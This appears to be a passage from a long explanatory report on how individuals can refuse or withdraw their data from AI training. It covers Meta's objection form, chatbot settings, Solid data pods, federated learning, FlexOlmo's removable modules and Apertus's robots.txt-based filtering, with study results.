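The teacher can ask her friend to object, hide the post or delete it, but she would have to ask every friend who posts about her. If her old school posts the photograph on its page, the school cannot object, because Meta's form does not accept objections for institutional accounts. The school would have to take the photograph down or stop showing it publicly. Under the Cologne court's reasoning, she could also ask Meta to remove the health information from its training data, if she knew the post existed.

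Goodwin's *Training of Meta's AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's guide, adds that Meta has a separate form for people without accounts, which also covers content that others share about them. The Hamburg regulator says the form applies to web pages and licensed data, and warns that it requires more detail and supporting documents. The regulator's advice on other people's photographs does not mention the form.

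| Material | Effect of the teacher's own objection |
|---|---|
| Her public posts, photographs and comments | Meta leaves them out of later training |
| Her posts that only friends can see | None needed, because Meta does not use them |
| A friend's public post about her | None, unless the friend also objects |
| A public post about her on a school's page | None, and the school cannot object |
| Her chats with Meta AI | Meta leaves them out of later training, according to its form in September 2025 |
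| Models that Meta has already trained | None |

Advice on late objections conflicts. RPTU's *Missed the meta AI deadline?* reports the consumer organisation's view that an objection made after 26 May 2025 protects only what a user publishes afterwards. The Hamburg regulator considers a late objection effective for all future training. Hamburg's view is more convincing, since Meta told the Cologne court that it would stop using such data in later training runs, so the information would gradually fade. Forbrukerrådet also argued that Meta could not treat 27 May as a deadline because the law allows objections at any time. But if the teacher had waited until December, any model trained in the meantime could have learned from all her old public posts.

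### What users wanted

In June 2025 the Gallup Institute surveyed 1,000 Meta users in Germany for noyb. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training. MLex's *Meta’s AI training opposed by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says* (2025) reports that 66% did not want this and 27% had not heard of the plans.

According to noyb (2025), 40% of Instagram users remembered the notice in the app and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21% remembered Meta telling them, compared with 48% of those over 60. People forget notices they have seen, so more than 40% may have received one. The Cologne court found the wording of the notices clear, but that does not show how many people read them.

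noyb commissioned the survey while it was considering a class action, and saying no to an interviewer costs nothing. Some of the 66% may not mind enough to fill in a form. The group also estimates that 68.5 million people in the EU never heard of the change, but 27% of its own total of 274 million users would be 74 million, and Germans may not be typical.

Neither the Irish regulator's statement nor noyb's account of the survey gives the number of people who objected, so the gap between wishes and objections can't be calculated exactly. At least the 27% who had not heard of the plans could hardly have objected to them, and evidence from other settings suggests that few of the rest would act either. Only about 1.4% of Californians have joined the state's data-deletion platform, and at most about 2% of the sites Cloudflare serves in five European countries use its ready-made option to refuse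 AI training. Meta's users had a notice and a good deal of press coverage, which may have raised their rate of objection.

The effect of the default depends on how many people act on their wishes. Take 1,000 users with the survey's proportions, so that 70 want their data used and 660 do not, and assume that the other 270 do nothing:

| Share of people who act on their wishes | Users whose posts Meta may use under opt-out | Under opt-in |
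|---|---|---|
| 100% | 340 | 70 |
| 50% | 670 | 35 |
| 10% | 934 | 7 |

If only one person in ten acts, the default determines the outcome for 927 of the 1,000. A small number of objections would therefore be weak evidence that people agree. An opt-in rule would err the other way by leaving out most of the 70 who are willing. But that mistake is easy to correct because people can agree later, whereas nobody can remove a post from a finished model.

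Even so, Pesch credits Meta with giving users more control than its rivals did by announcing its plans and offering a form. Many X users learned from a viral post that xAI was training Grok on their tweets by default. LinkedIn reportedly trained on its users' data before it updated its privacy policy.

### Chatbot settings

OpenAI and Anthropic also train on individual customers' chats unless the customer turns this off in the account settings. Anthropic may keep such chats for up to five years, so something a person typed in December 2026 could still be used to train a model in 2031.

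Meta trains on conversations with Meta AI, whether or not they are public. In May 2025 the Hamburg regulator wrote that users had no way to object to this. By September, according to Pesch, Meta's objection form covered "your interactions with AI at Meta features" as well as public posts. A European user can now refuse both with one form, though this takes more steps than a switch. In October 2026, according to Cole, Instagram users reached the form through the privacy centre, and it included a box for reasons. Users share walkthroughs to help one another find it.

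Meta does not offer Americans this choice. Cole, whose accounts are American, could not see the objection option from the United States. When she routed her connection through London, the option appeared, but the form returned an error message that it was only for people in certain regions.

A user's setting does not protect other people in the conversation. Meta promises in its form not to train on private messages between friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with Meta's AI. If the teacher sends a friend a voice message and the friend has Meta's software transcribe it, the recording may become training data without her knowledge, as Pesch points out. If she pastes her landlord's letter into a chatbot, whether his words are used for training depends on her setting.

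### Why a chat is worth more than a post

A public post, such as the teacher's plum-tree essay, mostly helps with pretraining. For post-training, a developer needs realistic requests, good answers and some sign of which answers people prefer, and a chat can supply all three. If the teacher asks for a letter to her landlord, replies "shorter, and less angry", and then thanks the chatbot for the next version, the developer has a real task, a failed attempt, the reason it failed and an answer that worked.

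Many chats are trivial or repetitive, and users sometimes approve of wrong answers, so a developer has to choose which chats to use. It can also keep only the user's request and pay a specialist, or use another model, to write a better answer. The user then contributes only the question, which shows the developer what people need help with.

Post-training the Olmo model also took about 130 times less text than pretraining it. If the developer selected a chat as long as the plum-tree essay, the chat would make up about one part in 35 million of the post-training text, while the essay makes up one part in 4.5 billion of the pretraining corpus. A text's share of the data is only a rough guide to its influence, but a data strike by chatbot users would remove scarcer material than a strike by people who post in public.

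The Cologne court did not rule on chats, because the consumer organisation had limited its case to public posts. The organisation even suggested that Meta could train on chats alone, as a less intrusive alternative to using everyone's posts. Part of the court's reasoning would favour a chatbot company, since the judges suggested that users are more likely to expect training that improves the product they use. But the judges also relied on the posts already being public, which a letter drafted privately with a chatbot is not.

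## Solid and other personal data stores

Meta's objection form and the chatbot settings apply to data that a company already holds. A personal data store keeps data in the person's own online storage. The best-known design is Solid, a set of open specifications started by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web. Each store in Solid is called a pod. A photo application built for Solid keeps pictures in the user's pod instead of its own database, so the user can switch to another application without moving the pictures.

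### How a pod grants and withdraws access

Suppose the retired teacher puts her diary, her hospital letters and some unpublished drafts in a pod. Solid identifies her by a web address, called a WebID. The page at that address lists her identity provider, the service that checks her password. This can be a different company from the one that hosts the pod.

Next she sets access rules. Under the Solid Community Group's *Web Access Control* (2022), a rule names a file or folder, the people it covers and what they may do. This one lets her friend Anna read a draft:

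```
<#anna>
    a acl:Authorization;
    acl:agent <https://anna.example/card#me>;
    acl:accessTo </drafts/plums>;
    acl:mode acl:Read.
```

The other modes are write, append and control. With append, a hospital can add a letter to a folder without being able to read the letters already there. Control lets someone change the access rules. A file without rules of its own inherits its folder's rules.

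Now the teacher opens a writing application that works with Solid. Morgan, Coburn and Bosquet (2022), in *Solid-OIDC Primer*, set out the exchange between the application, the identity provider and the pod. In outline:

1. The teacher gives the application her WebID, and the application finds her identity provider on that page.
2. The application sends her to the provider to log in, so it never sees her password.
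3. The provider issues a signed pass stating who she is, which application is acting for her and when the pass expires (ten minutes later, in the primer's example). The pass works only with a secret key that the application holds, so a thief who copies it cannot use it.
4. The application asks the pod for a draft. The pod refuses and points to the server that decides on access.
5. That server checks the pass and the access rules. If a rule allows the request, the application gets the draft.

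The teacher withdraws permission by deleting the rule. The application's next request then fails, unless it has an access token that is still valid for a few minutes.

The 2022 rules are better at identifying people than applications. The Solid Project's newer *Access Control Policy (ACP)* can also specify the application and the identity provider, so the teacher could let Anna read a draft in one application but not in another. Neither scheme's read permission distinguishes reading a draft to correct its spelling from reading it to train a model. *Toward Trustworthy Personal AI*, a 2026 workshop paper by Spadea, Carta and colleagues, proposes consent records that also state a purpose, such as "financial risk analysis". A pod can check which application is requesting which file each time, but it can't verify the stated purpose.

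### Flanders, the BBC and the missing user numbers

Inrupt, which Berners-Lee founded with John Bruce, sells server software for pods. It lists a BBC project that let people use their own viewing data while they watched television together, and a British bank that gave customers more control over their records. It gives no user numbers for either.

The largest programme is in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Its government set up a data company, Athumi, which became independent in May 2023. According to Inrupt, the aim was to make vaults available to all 6.5 million citizens. Belga's *Flemish government launches data company Athumi* reported that people would get their vaults through itsme, an identity app that many Belgians already have on their phones.

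Health was one of the first uses of Solid pods. By late 2024, five Belgian hospitals had begun storing information about patients' visits in pods, according to Slashdot's *Belgian Region Trials Web Founder's Data Privacy System*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Hasselt University's *The role of SOLID technology in healthcare* (2025) describes two surveys that store their answers in Athumi pods, one on the quality of hospital stays and one for people with a rare blood disease. Pods were also used for students' diplomas. At the time, the health project's speaker called Athumi's pods the only Solid system ready for production.

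Drimble's *Elke Vlaming een datakluis* (2026) carries a summary of an October 2026 report in the newspaper *De Tijd*, which found that Athumi had no vault ready after three years and tens of millions in starting capital, and that its losses were growing. This seems to contradict the earlier Hasselt account, but both could be right if the pods work in pilots and Athumi has never opened a general vault to citizens.

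Athumi's *Sovereign Data Spaces* (2026), a presentation from June, counts 13,396 connected organisations, 112 data streams and more than 23 million transactions. It does not give the number of people with a pod, and its totals may include the data exchanges that Athumi also runs between businesses.

Flemings like personal data vaults in general more than they like particular uses of them. *SOLIDMonitor* (Maes, Bourgeus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,500 Flemings in July and August 2024. Seven in ten were positive about the vaults and half could see themselves using one, but about a third were convinced by specific uses in media or transport and only about a quarter by an AI assistant. Respondents trusted the Flemish government most as a provider (65%), so public doubts about who would run the vaults are probably not the main obstacle to adoption.

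### From data vaults to personal agents

Despite that survey result, Inrupt has bet on AI assistants. Bruce (2025), in *Why Agentic Wallets™?*, recalls that Berners-Lee imagined a personal assistant called Charlie eight years earlier, and that he and Bruce expected it to take twenty years to arrive. The company now calls its pods wallets. Inrupt's *Enterprise Wallet Infrastructure* describes software that AI agents can read from directly, with permissions limited by time or purpose.

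The security expert Bruce Schneier, who works for Inrupt, reports in *Privacy for Agentic AI* that the company has finished a trial with Visa. The two companies are setting up a test environment where merchants, banks and language model developers can try the wallets for purchases that agents make. Spadea and colleagues sketch a more ambitious version, in which a health agent detects from the owner's sleep data that she is close to burnout and asks a scheduling agent to clear her diary. The people whose meetings the scheduling agent cancels would learn only that the time is taken.

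Pods suit AI agents better than they suit model training. An agent reads a teacher's hospital letters from her pod each time she asks about them, so she can later revoke its access. But if the agent sends the letters to a model on a company's servers, the company's terms and her chatbot settings determine whether they become training data.

### What a pod cannot reach

A pod protects data best when no copy exists outside it. A crawler cannot collect the teacher's diary, whatever name it gives, because the pod refuses any request its rules don't allow.

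The pod's rules do not apply to copies held elsewhere, such as the plum-tree essay on her blog, or to anything she or her friends post on Facebook.

The pod also cannot control what the writing application does with a draft after reading it. The application may have saved a copy, which deleting the access rule does not remove. The pod's owner can rely on the application's terms or on data-protection law, under which she may withdraw consent and ask for erasure, but she would first have to know what the company kept. The pod's log would help because it can show which application read which file and when, a record that people who object to a web crawl rarely have.

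### Why withdrawal stops at the model

If the company that owns the application has trained a model on the draft, it will struggle to undo this even if it is honest. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) observe that developers usually decide once which data to include and can do little to remove its effect later. Their system, FlexOlmo, is an attempt to solve this problem.

The reliable way to remove a text from a model is to train the model again without it. Training the public model in *FlexOlmo*, a small model with 7 billion weights, on a trillion tokens took 512 specialised processors three days, or about 37,000 processor-hours. A developer would have to repeat this for every withdrawal. The developer could instead save up requests and apply them to the next model it trains, which is roughly what Meta told the Cologne court it would do, but people would keep using the old model until then.

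Machine unlearning adjusts the finished model instead of retraining it. One method runs training in reverse, raising the penalty, −log p, on the text to be forgotten. But the same weights also hold what the model learned from everyone else. A strong adjustment may make the model forget what it learned from other gardeners about plum trees, while a weak one leaves traces of the text. Researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten material after a little further training, and even after rounding the weights to make the model cheaper to run.

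Checking the result is harder still. The ideal test compares the adjusted model with one trained from scratch without the text, but a developer who had the retrained model would not need the adjusted one. A model that no longer repeats the draft may have learned to refuse without forgetting it. Membership tests are too weak to help much. A test that detected only 10% of the texts a developer used would wrongly count the other 90% as forgotten, even if the developer had done nothing to remove them.

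For a person's withdrawal to affect a trained model, developers have to plan for it before training starts, either by limiting how much the model learns from any one person or by keeping each person's contribution in a separate part of the model.

### Federated learning over pods

Federated learning limits what leaves the pod. The organiser sends the current model to each participant's device, which trains it on the data there and returns only the change in the weights. The organiser averages the changes, updates the model and sends it out again.

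The changes can still reveal something about the data. Differential privacy reduces this risk by capping each person's change and adding random noise. Suppose three people's data would move one weight by +0.9, −0.1 and +0.1. The average is +0.3, and nearly all of it comes from one person. With a cap of 0.2 in either direction, the changes become +0.2, −0.1 and +0.1, and the average falls to about +0.07. The noise then hides most of each person's remaining influence.

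Formally, adding or removing one person's data may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. At ε = 0.1, that is a factor of about 1.11. With such a tight limit, the teacher has little leverage from withdrawing her data, because the model would be almost the same without it. The limit also prevents the model from learning something that only she knows.

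Spadea and colleagues tried federated learning on a US survey of household finances, to predict which consumers were in financial distress. They compared it with a central model trained on all the data and with separate models for each state:

| Model | F1 score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Central, all data in one place | 42.4% | 74.1% |
| Federated | 42.2% | 71.4% |
| Separate model for each state | 33.3% on average | Not given |

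The F1 score combines the share of distressed consumers a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. The federated model lost little on this measure. It lost more on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a distressed consumer above one who is not distressed, but the drop of almost three points is still modest.

The comparison with state models suggests that each participant held a whole state's data, not one person's. The trials also used simulated pods and came before full integration with Solid. Real pods would be harder to use because, as *Scalable and Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Data Generation on Decentralised Web* (2023) points out, a pod stores data but cannot run a training program. The paper proposes secure multi-party computation, in which several servers each hold a fragment of everyone's data that looks meaningless on its own, and calculate a result together without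 any of them seeing the whole. Spadea and colleagues would instead use the owner's device, where her browser would hold a compressed language model and train only a small set of added weights.

That could work for a small personal model. But pretraining a large one needs thousands of fast processors working in step, and nobody appears to have attempted it across people's pods.

### Vana's data collectives

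Vana, a start-up with roots at MIT, pools data from many people. Members download their own records from a platform, as privacy laws entitle them to do, and add them in encrypted form to a collective. The collective votes on who may use the data, and contributors receive cryptocurrency.

More than 140,000 people contributed Reddit data to one of these collectives. Reddit accused Vana of exploiting its export system and closed the collective's forum on the site. In 2025 Vana and Flower AI, a federated-learning software company, trained Collective-1, a language model with 7 billion weights, on processors distributed across the internet. It was the same size as FlexOlmo's public model and far smaller than commercial models.

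Vana's co-founder Anna Kazlauskas also co-wrote the catalogue of data deals, so her company stands to benefit from its finding that creators are seldom paid. A collective is still a sensible way to address this, because one person's ordinary text is worth only cents.

Pooling data is less useful for withdrawing it. Members can vote on future buyers, and a collective that is the only holder of a model's weights can stop offering the model. But when a single member leaves, the finished model still contains whatever it learned from her data. Private messages raise another problem because they include the words of other people, who may never have heard of Vana.

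### FlexOlmo: a module that the owner can remove

Shi and colleagues put each data owner's contribution in a separate part of the model. Each owner downloads the same public model, adds a new module beside the public one, and trains only the new module, using data that stays on the owner's premises. The owner then shares only the new module.

A small component called a router scores how relevant each module is to the text being processed and combines the modules accordingly. If it scores a maths module at 2 and the public module at 1, a standard formula turns the scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is a mixture of the two in those proportions. An owner who wants to leave asks for their module and its row in the router to be deleted. The public module then takes the full weight, and no retraining is necessary.

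This works because the other modules were never trained on the departing owner's data. According to the paper, removal is therefore complete. An optional last step weakens this claim slightly, because it adjusts the whole router on public texts chosen for their resemblance to each owner's data. Skipping that step makes removal cleaner and lowers the model's benchmark average only a little, from 52.4 to 51.3.

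The full model has eight modules, one public and seven that stand in for private owners and cover material such as news, code, academic papers and Reddit posts. No company contributed a private archive. Each of the seven stand-in modules trained on 50 billion tokens. The combined model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion at a time.

A smaller trial with four modules (public, maths, educational text and code) shows what the separation costs. The scores are averages over benchmark tests, out of 100:

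| Model | All tests | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| One model on pooled data, same computing | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| One model on pooled data, twice the computing | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

Developers who could pool all the data and use twice the computing power would score nearly four points higher than FlexOlmo, mostly because of gains in code and reasoning. For data owners who would otherwise contribute nothing, the relevant comparison is with the public model, which FlexOlmo beats by a wide margin. The paper reports a 41% gain, but its averages imply 30% in this trial and 24% in the full model.

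When Shi and colleagues removed the news module from the full model, the model wrote worse news articles but did about as well as before on unrelated tasks. This is good evidence that an opt-out can change what a model does without harming its unrelated abilities.

Others might still be able to recover an owner's data from the module. To test this, the researchers gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the maths set and generated ten continuations for each. FlexOlmo nearly reproduced 0.7% of the documents, compared with 1.6% for a model trained only on the maths data and 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on the set. The maths set was the most exposed because it was the smallest and the module was trained on it in three passes. Even 0.7% would be too much for hospital records, and the paper recommends differential privacy for sensitive data.

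FlexOlmo suits a publisher or a hospital group much better than an individual such as a retired teacher. If each person contributed 50,000 tokens of letters and messages, a module trained on 50 billion tokens would need a million people, or somewhat fewer if training went through their text more than once. Removing the module would remove everyone's data, so removing only the teacher's would require retraining it. If 1% of members left each year, about 27 would leave each day. The practical solution would be to retrain the module monthly without the data of everyone who had left. Each retraining would use a twentieth of the tokens that the public model needed.

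Deletion also has to reach every copy. Shi and colleagues published their model's weights, as academic projects often do, and nobody can recall a module from people who have downloaded it. Owners who want to be able to withdraw their data completely would have to insist that the model run only on the developer's servers.

### Intermediaries under EU and Indian law

Most people will not manage their own access rules, so governments have begun to regulate companies that do it for them. The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since 24 September 2023, covers services that connect people or companies holding data with those who want to use it. These intermediaries must notify a national authority and may not use the data for their own purposes, such as training a model. Services that existed before the law had until September 2025 to comply.

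By late 2025 the Commission's public list contained only a few dozen intermediaries for the whole EU, many of them serving businesses. That November the Commission proposed merging the act into another data law and making registration voluntary, arguing that the rules had put companies off. It may be right, but relaxing the rules would not create demand for the intermediaries' services.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 provides for consent managers, which let people grant, review and withdraw consent to many companies in one place. The rules published in November 2025 require a consent manager to be an Indian company with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees (roughly $220,000), to keep consent records for seven years, and to pass data along in a form it cannot read. The rules scheduled registration to start in November 2026 and the main duties of companies that use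 data to start in May 2027, so consent managers have no track record yet.

India's account aggregators, which carry financial records between banks and lenders with the customer's consent, are an encouraging precedent. They had more than 100 million users by the summer of 2025, and they grew because consenting gets borrowers a faster loan decision. People have no similar immediate incentive to use a consent manager for AI training. The act also excludes personal data that people have made public themselves, so even a popular consent manager would not cover the teacher's blog.

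### Supply without demand

The case for personal data stores is strongest where they offer something the web does not. A developer who trains on pod data knows whose it is, when that person agreed to its use and what they agreed to, a record that crawled text lacks. The developer can also get material that crawlers can't reach, such as medical histories.

No large AI developer appears to have announced that it trains on data from Solid pods, and current pod projects use them for surveys, diplomas and shopping. This is understandable because developers already have free web text and their own users' chats. To buy the same kind of data from pods, they would have to ask people one at a time, handle many formats, and accept that people might later withdraw their data.

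Few people will move their records into a pod until useful applications read from it, and developers have little reason to build those applications while the pods are empty. Flanders has spent public money trying to solve this problem, but so far it has produced only pilots. Personal agents might do better, since an assistant that can read its owner's diary and hospital letters is useful from the first day, even if nobody else has a pod. However, three in four respondents to the Flemish survey were not persuaded by the AI assistant, which is a reason not to count on this.

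Medical data is the most likely exception on the training side. Patients' records are scarce, the law already restricts them, and a hospital group could train a FlexOlmo module without sending any records to a developer. The hospitals would then control whether the records were used in training, and a patient who objected would have to persuade them to retrain the module without hers.

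## Apertus: a model trained on what owners allow

A hospital that keeps its records on its own servers can refuse a developer by withholding them, but website owners usually refuse after a crawl, so the developer has to remove copies it already holds. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss language model, removed such copies from twelve years of crawls, and some of them ran an experiment to measure the effect on performance.

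The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025 in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They publish the weights, the code and the training data. Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5* reports that version 1.5, which also accepts images and audio, came out in late July 2026. The team's technical report followed in October.

### Applying new refusals to old crawls

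In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) started from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, collections of English and non-English text drawn from Common Crawl. They took the million websites that had contributed the most text to each collection and checked the January 2025 robots.txt file of every site that still responded. If the file blocked all crawlers, or the crawler of any one of eleven organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Common Crawl, they removed the site's pages from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.

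| Collection | Tokens before | Tokens after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb) | 4.9 trillion | 4.5 trillion | About 8% |
| Other languages (FineWeb-2) | 47 trillion | 45 trillion | About 4% |

Outside English, the losses fell mainly on the major European languages.

The Apertus team treats a block on GPTBot alone as a refusal of AI training in general, so its rule removes more than site owners literally asked for. By the team's count, about a third of the removed English documents came from sites that did not block Common Crawl's crawler.

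The rule also misses some refusals. The team checked only sites in the top million, so a small personal blog would probably stay in the corpus even if its owner had opted out. It also counts a missing robots.txt file as permission. Because the filter matches crawler names, it misses refusals made in a Content-Signal line, in a registry or inside Cloudflare's network.

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, applied the same recipe to the new data for version 1.5, but continued training from the finished 1.0 models instead of starting again. If a newspaper first opted out in the summer of 2025, the 2 to 4 trillion tokens added for version 1.5 exclude its articles, but the weights still contain whatever the model learned from them in version 1.0.

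Owners can check part of this themselves. The OSAI Index (2025), which rates how open AI models are, links to the team's published lists of blocked domains and to the robots.txt files behind them. The disclosures that EU law requires are less consistent. AIAL graded the training-data summary for version 1.0 at 92.9% for transparency, its highest score by then. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* gives the newer summary 54.2%. The assessors note that this summary declares the use of crawlers but doesn't explain how the team used them. They also write that it largely meets the same standards as the earlier one, so the drop is hard to interpret.

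### The data compliance gap at small scale

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) tested how much performance a model loses through compliance, and introduced the term "data compliance gap". Its three senior authors also lead Apertus, so they had an interest in finding that the loss was small, though they did report losses.

The experiment compared two models, each with 1.5 billion weights and trained from scratch. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu, and the other on the same collection minus the sites that had opted out by January 2025, a reduction of 8%. Both models had the same design and settings, and each used 100 billion training tokens. This is a leave-one-out comparison in which all the opted-out sites are removed together.

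The team then trained a third model on the compliant collection without 1,158 news publishers, as if the whole news industry had opted out. That removed about another 4% of the tokens. All three models took ten standard tests, mostly multiple-choice questions on school science, general knowledge and common sense:

| Training data | Average of ten tests | Winogrande | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
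| All sites | 42.5 | 52.2 | 41.4 |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8 | 57.5 | 41.1 |
| Without opted-out sites or news publishers | 42.6 | 55.2 | 41.4 |

The compliant model's small lead comes entirely from Winogrande, which asks which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. Dropping newspapers and medical sites should not make a model better at that, so the difference is probably chance. On the other nine tests the unfiltered model leads by 0.3 points, which is just as negligible. (The third model's ten scores actually average 42.8, not the 42.6 that the paper prints.)

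An average near 42 also obscures how close to chance these models score on some tests. The unfiltered model scored 52.2 on Winogrande, where guessing between two options would give 50, and 20.8 on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among five would give 20. A model already scoring near chance cannot lose much when a source is removed, so several of the ten tests could hardly have detected a loss.

The experiment also doesn't test the effect of having less text. The compliant collection still held about 4.5 trillion tokens, and each model trained on only 100 billion, or about 2% of that. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a different mixture, with slightly fewer news and science articles and slightly more personal blogs. A developer that had already used all the available web text would also lose some of its training text by complying.

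Within those limits, Fan and colleagues found that a model trained without newspapers did no worse on questions about recent changes in the world and about political claims, contrary to their expectations. They think smaller sites and republished articles supplied the same facts.

### Where compliance cost something

The compliant model did worse on factual questions about information in tables, lists or databases, and on those that use claims deliberately altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that tables are common in the scientific and medical documents that opt-outs remove, and that newspaper articles help a model to resist false claims. They did not test either explanation separately, and the second fits poorly with their finding that news publishers hardly matter.

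They studied medicine more closely, by adding refused text back at the end of training. They took a compliant model that had read 1.6 trillion tokens and trained copies of it on another 100 billion. One copy saw only compliant text. The others also saw text from major sites that had opted out, either news, medical, or maths and science sites. The scores at 1.7 trillion tokens were:

| Refused text added back | PubMedQA (biomedical research) | Health and science claims |
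|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| News | 61.2 | 44.7 |
| Medical | 63.0 | 46.9 |
| Maths and science | 61.6 | 45.6 |

Adding medical text raised the scores by 1.6 and 2.4 points. The other additions shifted them by up to 1.1 points, which indicates the size of the noise. The medical gain is therefore probably real but modest, and it did not appear on PubMedQA in a shorter run of 100 billion tokens. On the wider set of factual questions, the gaps narrowed as training went on.

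The medical text came from nine sites, including WebMD, Healthline and the journals of the American Medical Association. Together they held about 10 billion tokens, ten times as many as the ten news sites in the comparison, so the medical effect may partly reflect the amount of text. It still shows that a few refusals can matter when they are concentrated in one subject.

### Copies that survive an opt-out

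Fan and colleagues also measured how much refused text stays in a compliant corpus as copies on other sites. They looked for documents that shared a 50-gram, a run of 50 consecutive units of text, with pages from three sites that had opted out:

| Source of the matching passages | Share of documents, all sites | Share of documents, compliant |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| Medical Xpress, a medical news site | 0.702% | 0.637% |
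| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 0.539% | 0.348% |

Roughly 70% of the documents that overlapped with the New York Times remained after filtering, adjusted for the smaller corpus. One was a personal website that had republished an article about Google's quantum computing laboratory. The site's owner had not blocked any crawlers, so the filter did not remove it.

Some of the overlap does not come from leaked copies. Medical Xpress republishes press releases, so a match may be the university's own version. A Stack Exchange answer quoted Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which also appears on Wikiquote. But for the New York Times, the researchers checked manually and found that many of the remaining matches were republished articles.

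Because so much text survived, opting out only slightly changed what the models learned from the newspaper. The researchers gave each model the openings of 12,800 New York Times articles and compared its continuations with the originals. The compliant model's longest exact match was about 8% shorter on average. On 1,000 four-option questions about facts in the articles, the unfiltered model scored 28.9% and the compliant one 27.5%, where guessing would give 25%. A score on 1,000 questions varies by about 1.4 points through chance, as much as the gap between the two models, though Fan and colleagues count the gap as lost knowledge. A compliant model trained for longer, on 1.7 trillion tokens, scored 30.2%.

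Apertus has a separate defence against recitation, the Goldfish loss, which also works on copies. During training, the program skips the penalty for about 2% of the tokens, or some 26 in the plum-tree essay. A formula picks them based on the 50 preceding tokens, so the program skips the same ones whenever an identical passage appears. The model never learns those words from that passage and tends to go wrong when it reaches one. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this prevented verbatim recall even of passages that appeared 128 times in training, while small models trained this way did about as well on other tests. Under the Munich court's reasoning, which treats memorised lyrics as copies inside the model, this could protect a developer more than the opt-out filter does. It does not help an owner who wanted the model to learn nothing from her work.

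### Treating silence as yes or as no

Apertus works on an opt-out basis, whereas an opt-in corpus is usually limited to openly licensed text. The best-known example is the Common Pile, released in 2025 by Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues. It contains eight terabytes of text that is openly licensed or out of copyright, drawn from 30 sources such as research papers, old books and government documents. The team used it to train two models with 7 billion weights each, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Both performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computation but were not restricted to such text.

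The Common Pile shows that a developer can use permitted text alone to build a small model that is competent by the standards of 2023, when Llama 1 and 2 came out. Scaling up would be harder, because the Common Pile's eight terabytes amount to only around 2 trillion tokens, at about four bytes per token. The larger Apertus model was trained on 15 trillion, which would have taken more than seven passes through the Common Pile. Apertus's two web collections still held almost 50 trillion tokens after the opt-out filter.

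Xu and colleagues had the same problem with images. For version 1.5 they used MINT-1T, a very large collection of web pages with their pictures. They compared two ways of filtering it and chose the exclusion list, which drops sites known to have refused and removed about 2% of the collection. An allow-list that kept only sites whose robots.txt rules the team already had on file would have discarded about 96%.

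Most of the sites behind the 96% figure were missing from the team's records, and an allow-list treats an unchecked site as a refusal, so the figure does not show that nearly all of those owners object. Checking more sites would shrink the figure. But a robots.txt file that doesn't mention AI is weaker evidence of agreement than an open licence, so an allow-list based on real consent could be shorter still.

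Xu and colleagues could apply neither filter to image collections that, like CommonPool, do not record the page where a picture appeared.

Licences and crawler rules can also contradict each other. BioMed Central, one of the nine medical sites, publishes open-access research that others may generally reuse, and answers on Stack Exchange have an open licence. Both sites bar AI crawlers. The rules would treat three kinds of page as follows:

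| Rule | Page on a site that blocks only GPTBot | Page on a site nobody has checked | Openly licensed article on a site that blocks AI crawlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus exclusion list | Removed | Kept | Removed |
| Allow-list of checked sites | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Open licences only | Kept only if licensed | Kept only if licensed | Kept |

An opt-in corpus could therefore recover some of the medical knowledge that an opt-out corpus loses, if the developer obtained the articles from another source. Apertus already mixes the two approaches, since it accepts only permissively licensed code files, including some from the Common Pile.

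### How Apertus 1.5 compares with other models

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their small models may not predict what happens in large ones. Pretraining the 70-billion-weight Apertus took roughly 7,000 times as much computation as one of their models. Larger models memorise more, so they might lose more when a source disappears. Measuring the gap at full size would require training a second model of that size on unfiltered data, which nobody appears to have done. The first run occupied more than 4,000 Nvidia chips for several months, and the electricity alone cost over a million Swiss francs, according to *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW).

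Comparisons between finished models are cheaper but mix many causes. Xu and colleagues tested the larger Apertus 1.5 against other open models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. OLMo, from the Allen Institute, is fully open like Apertus. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are open-weight, meaning that the companies publish the weights but not the training data. The figures are percentages:

| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B |
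|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 87.6 | 89.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 61.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 74.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 96.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 88.0 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 74.3 |

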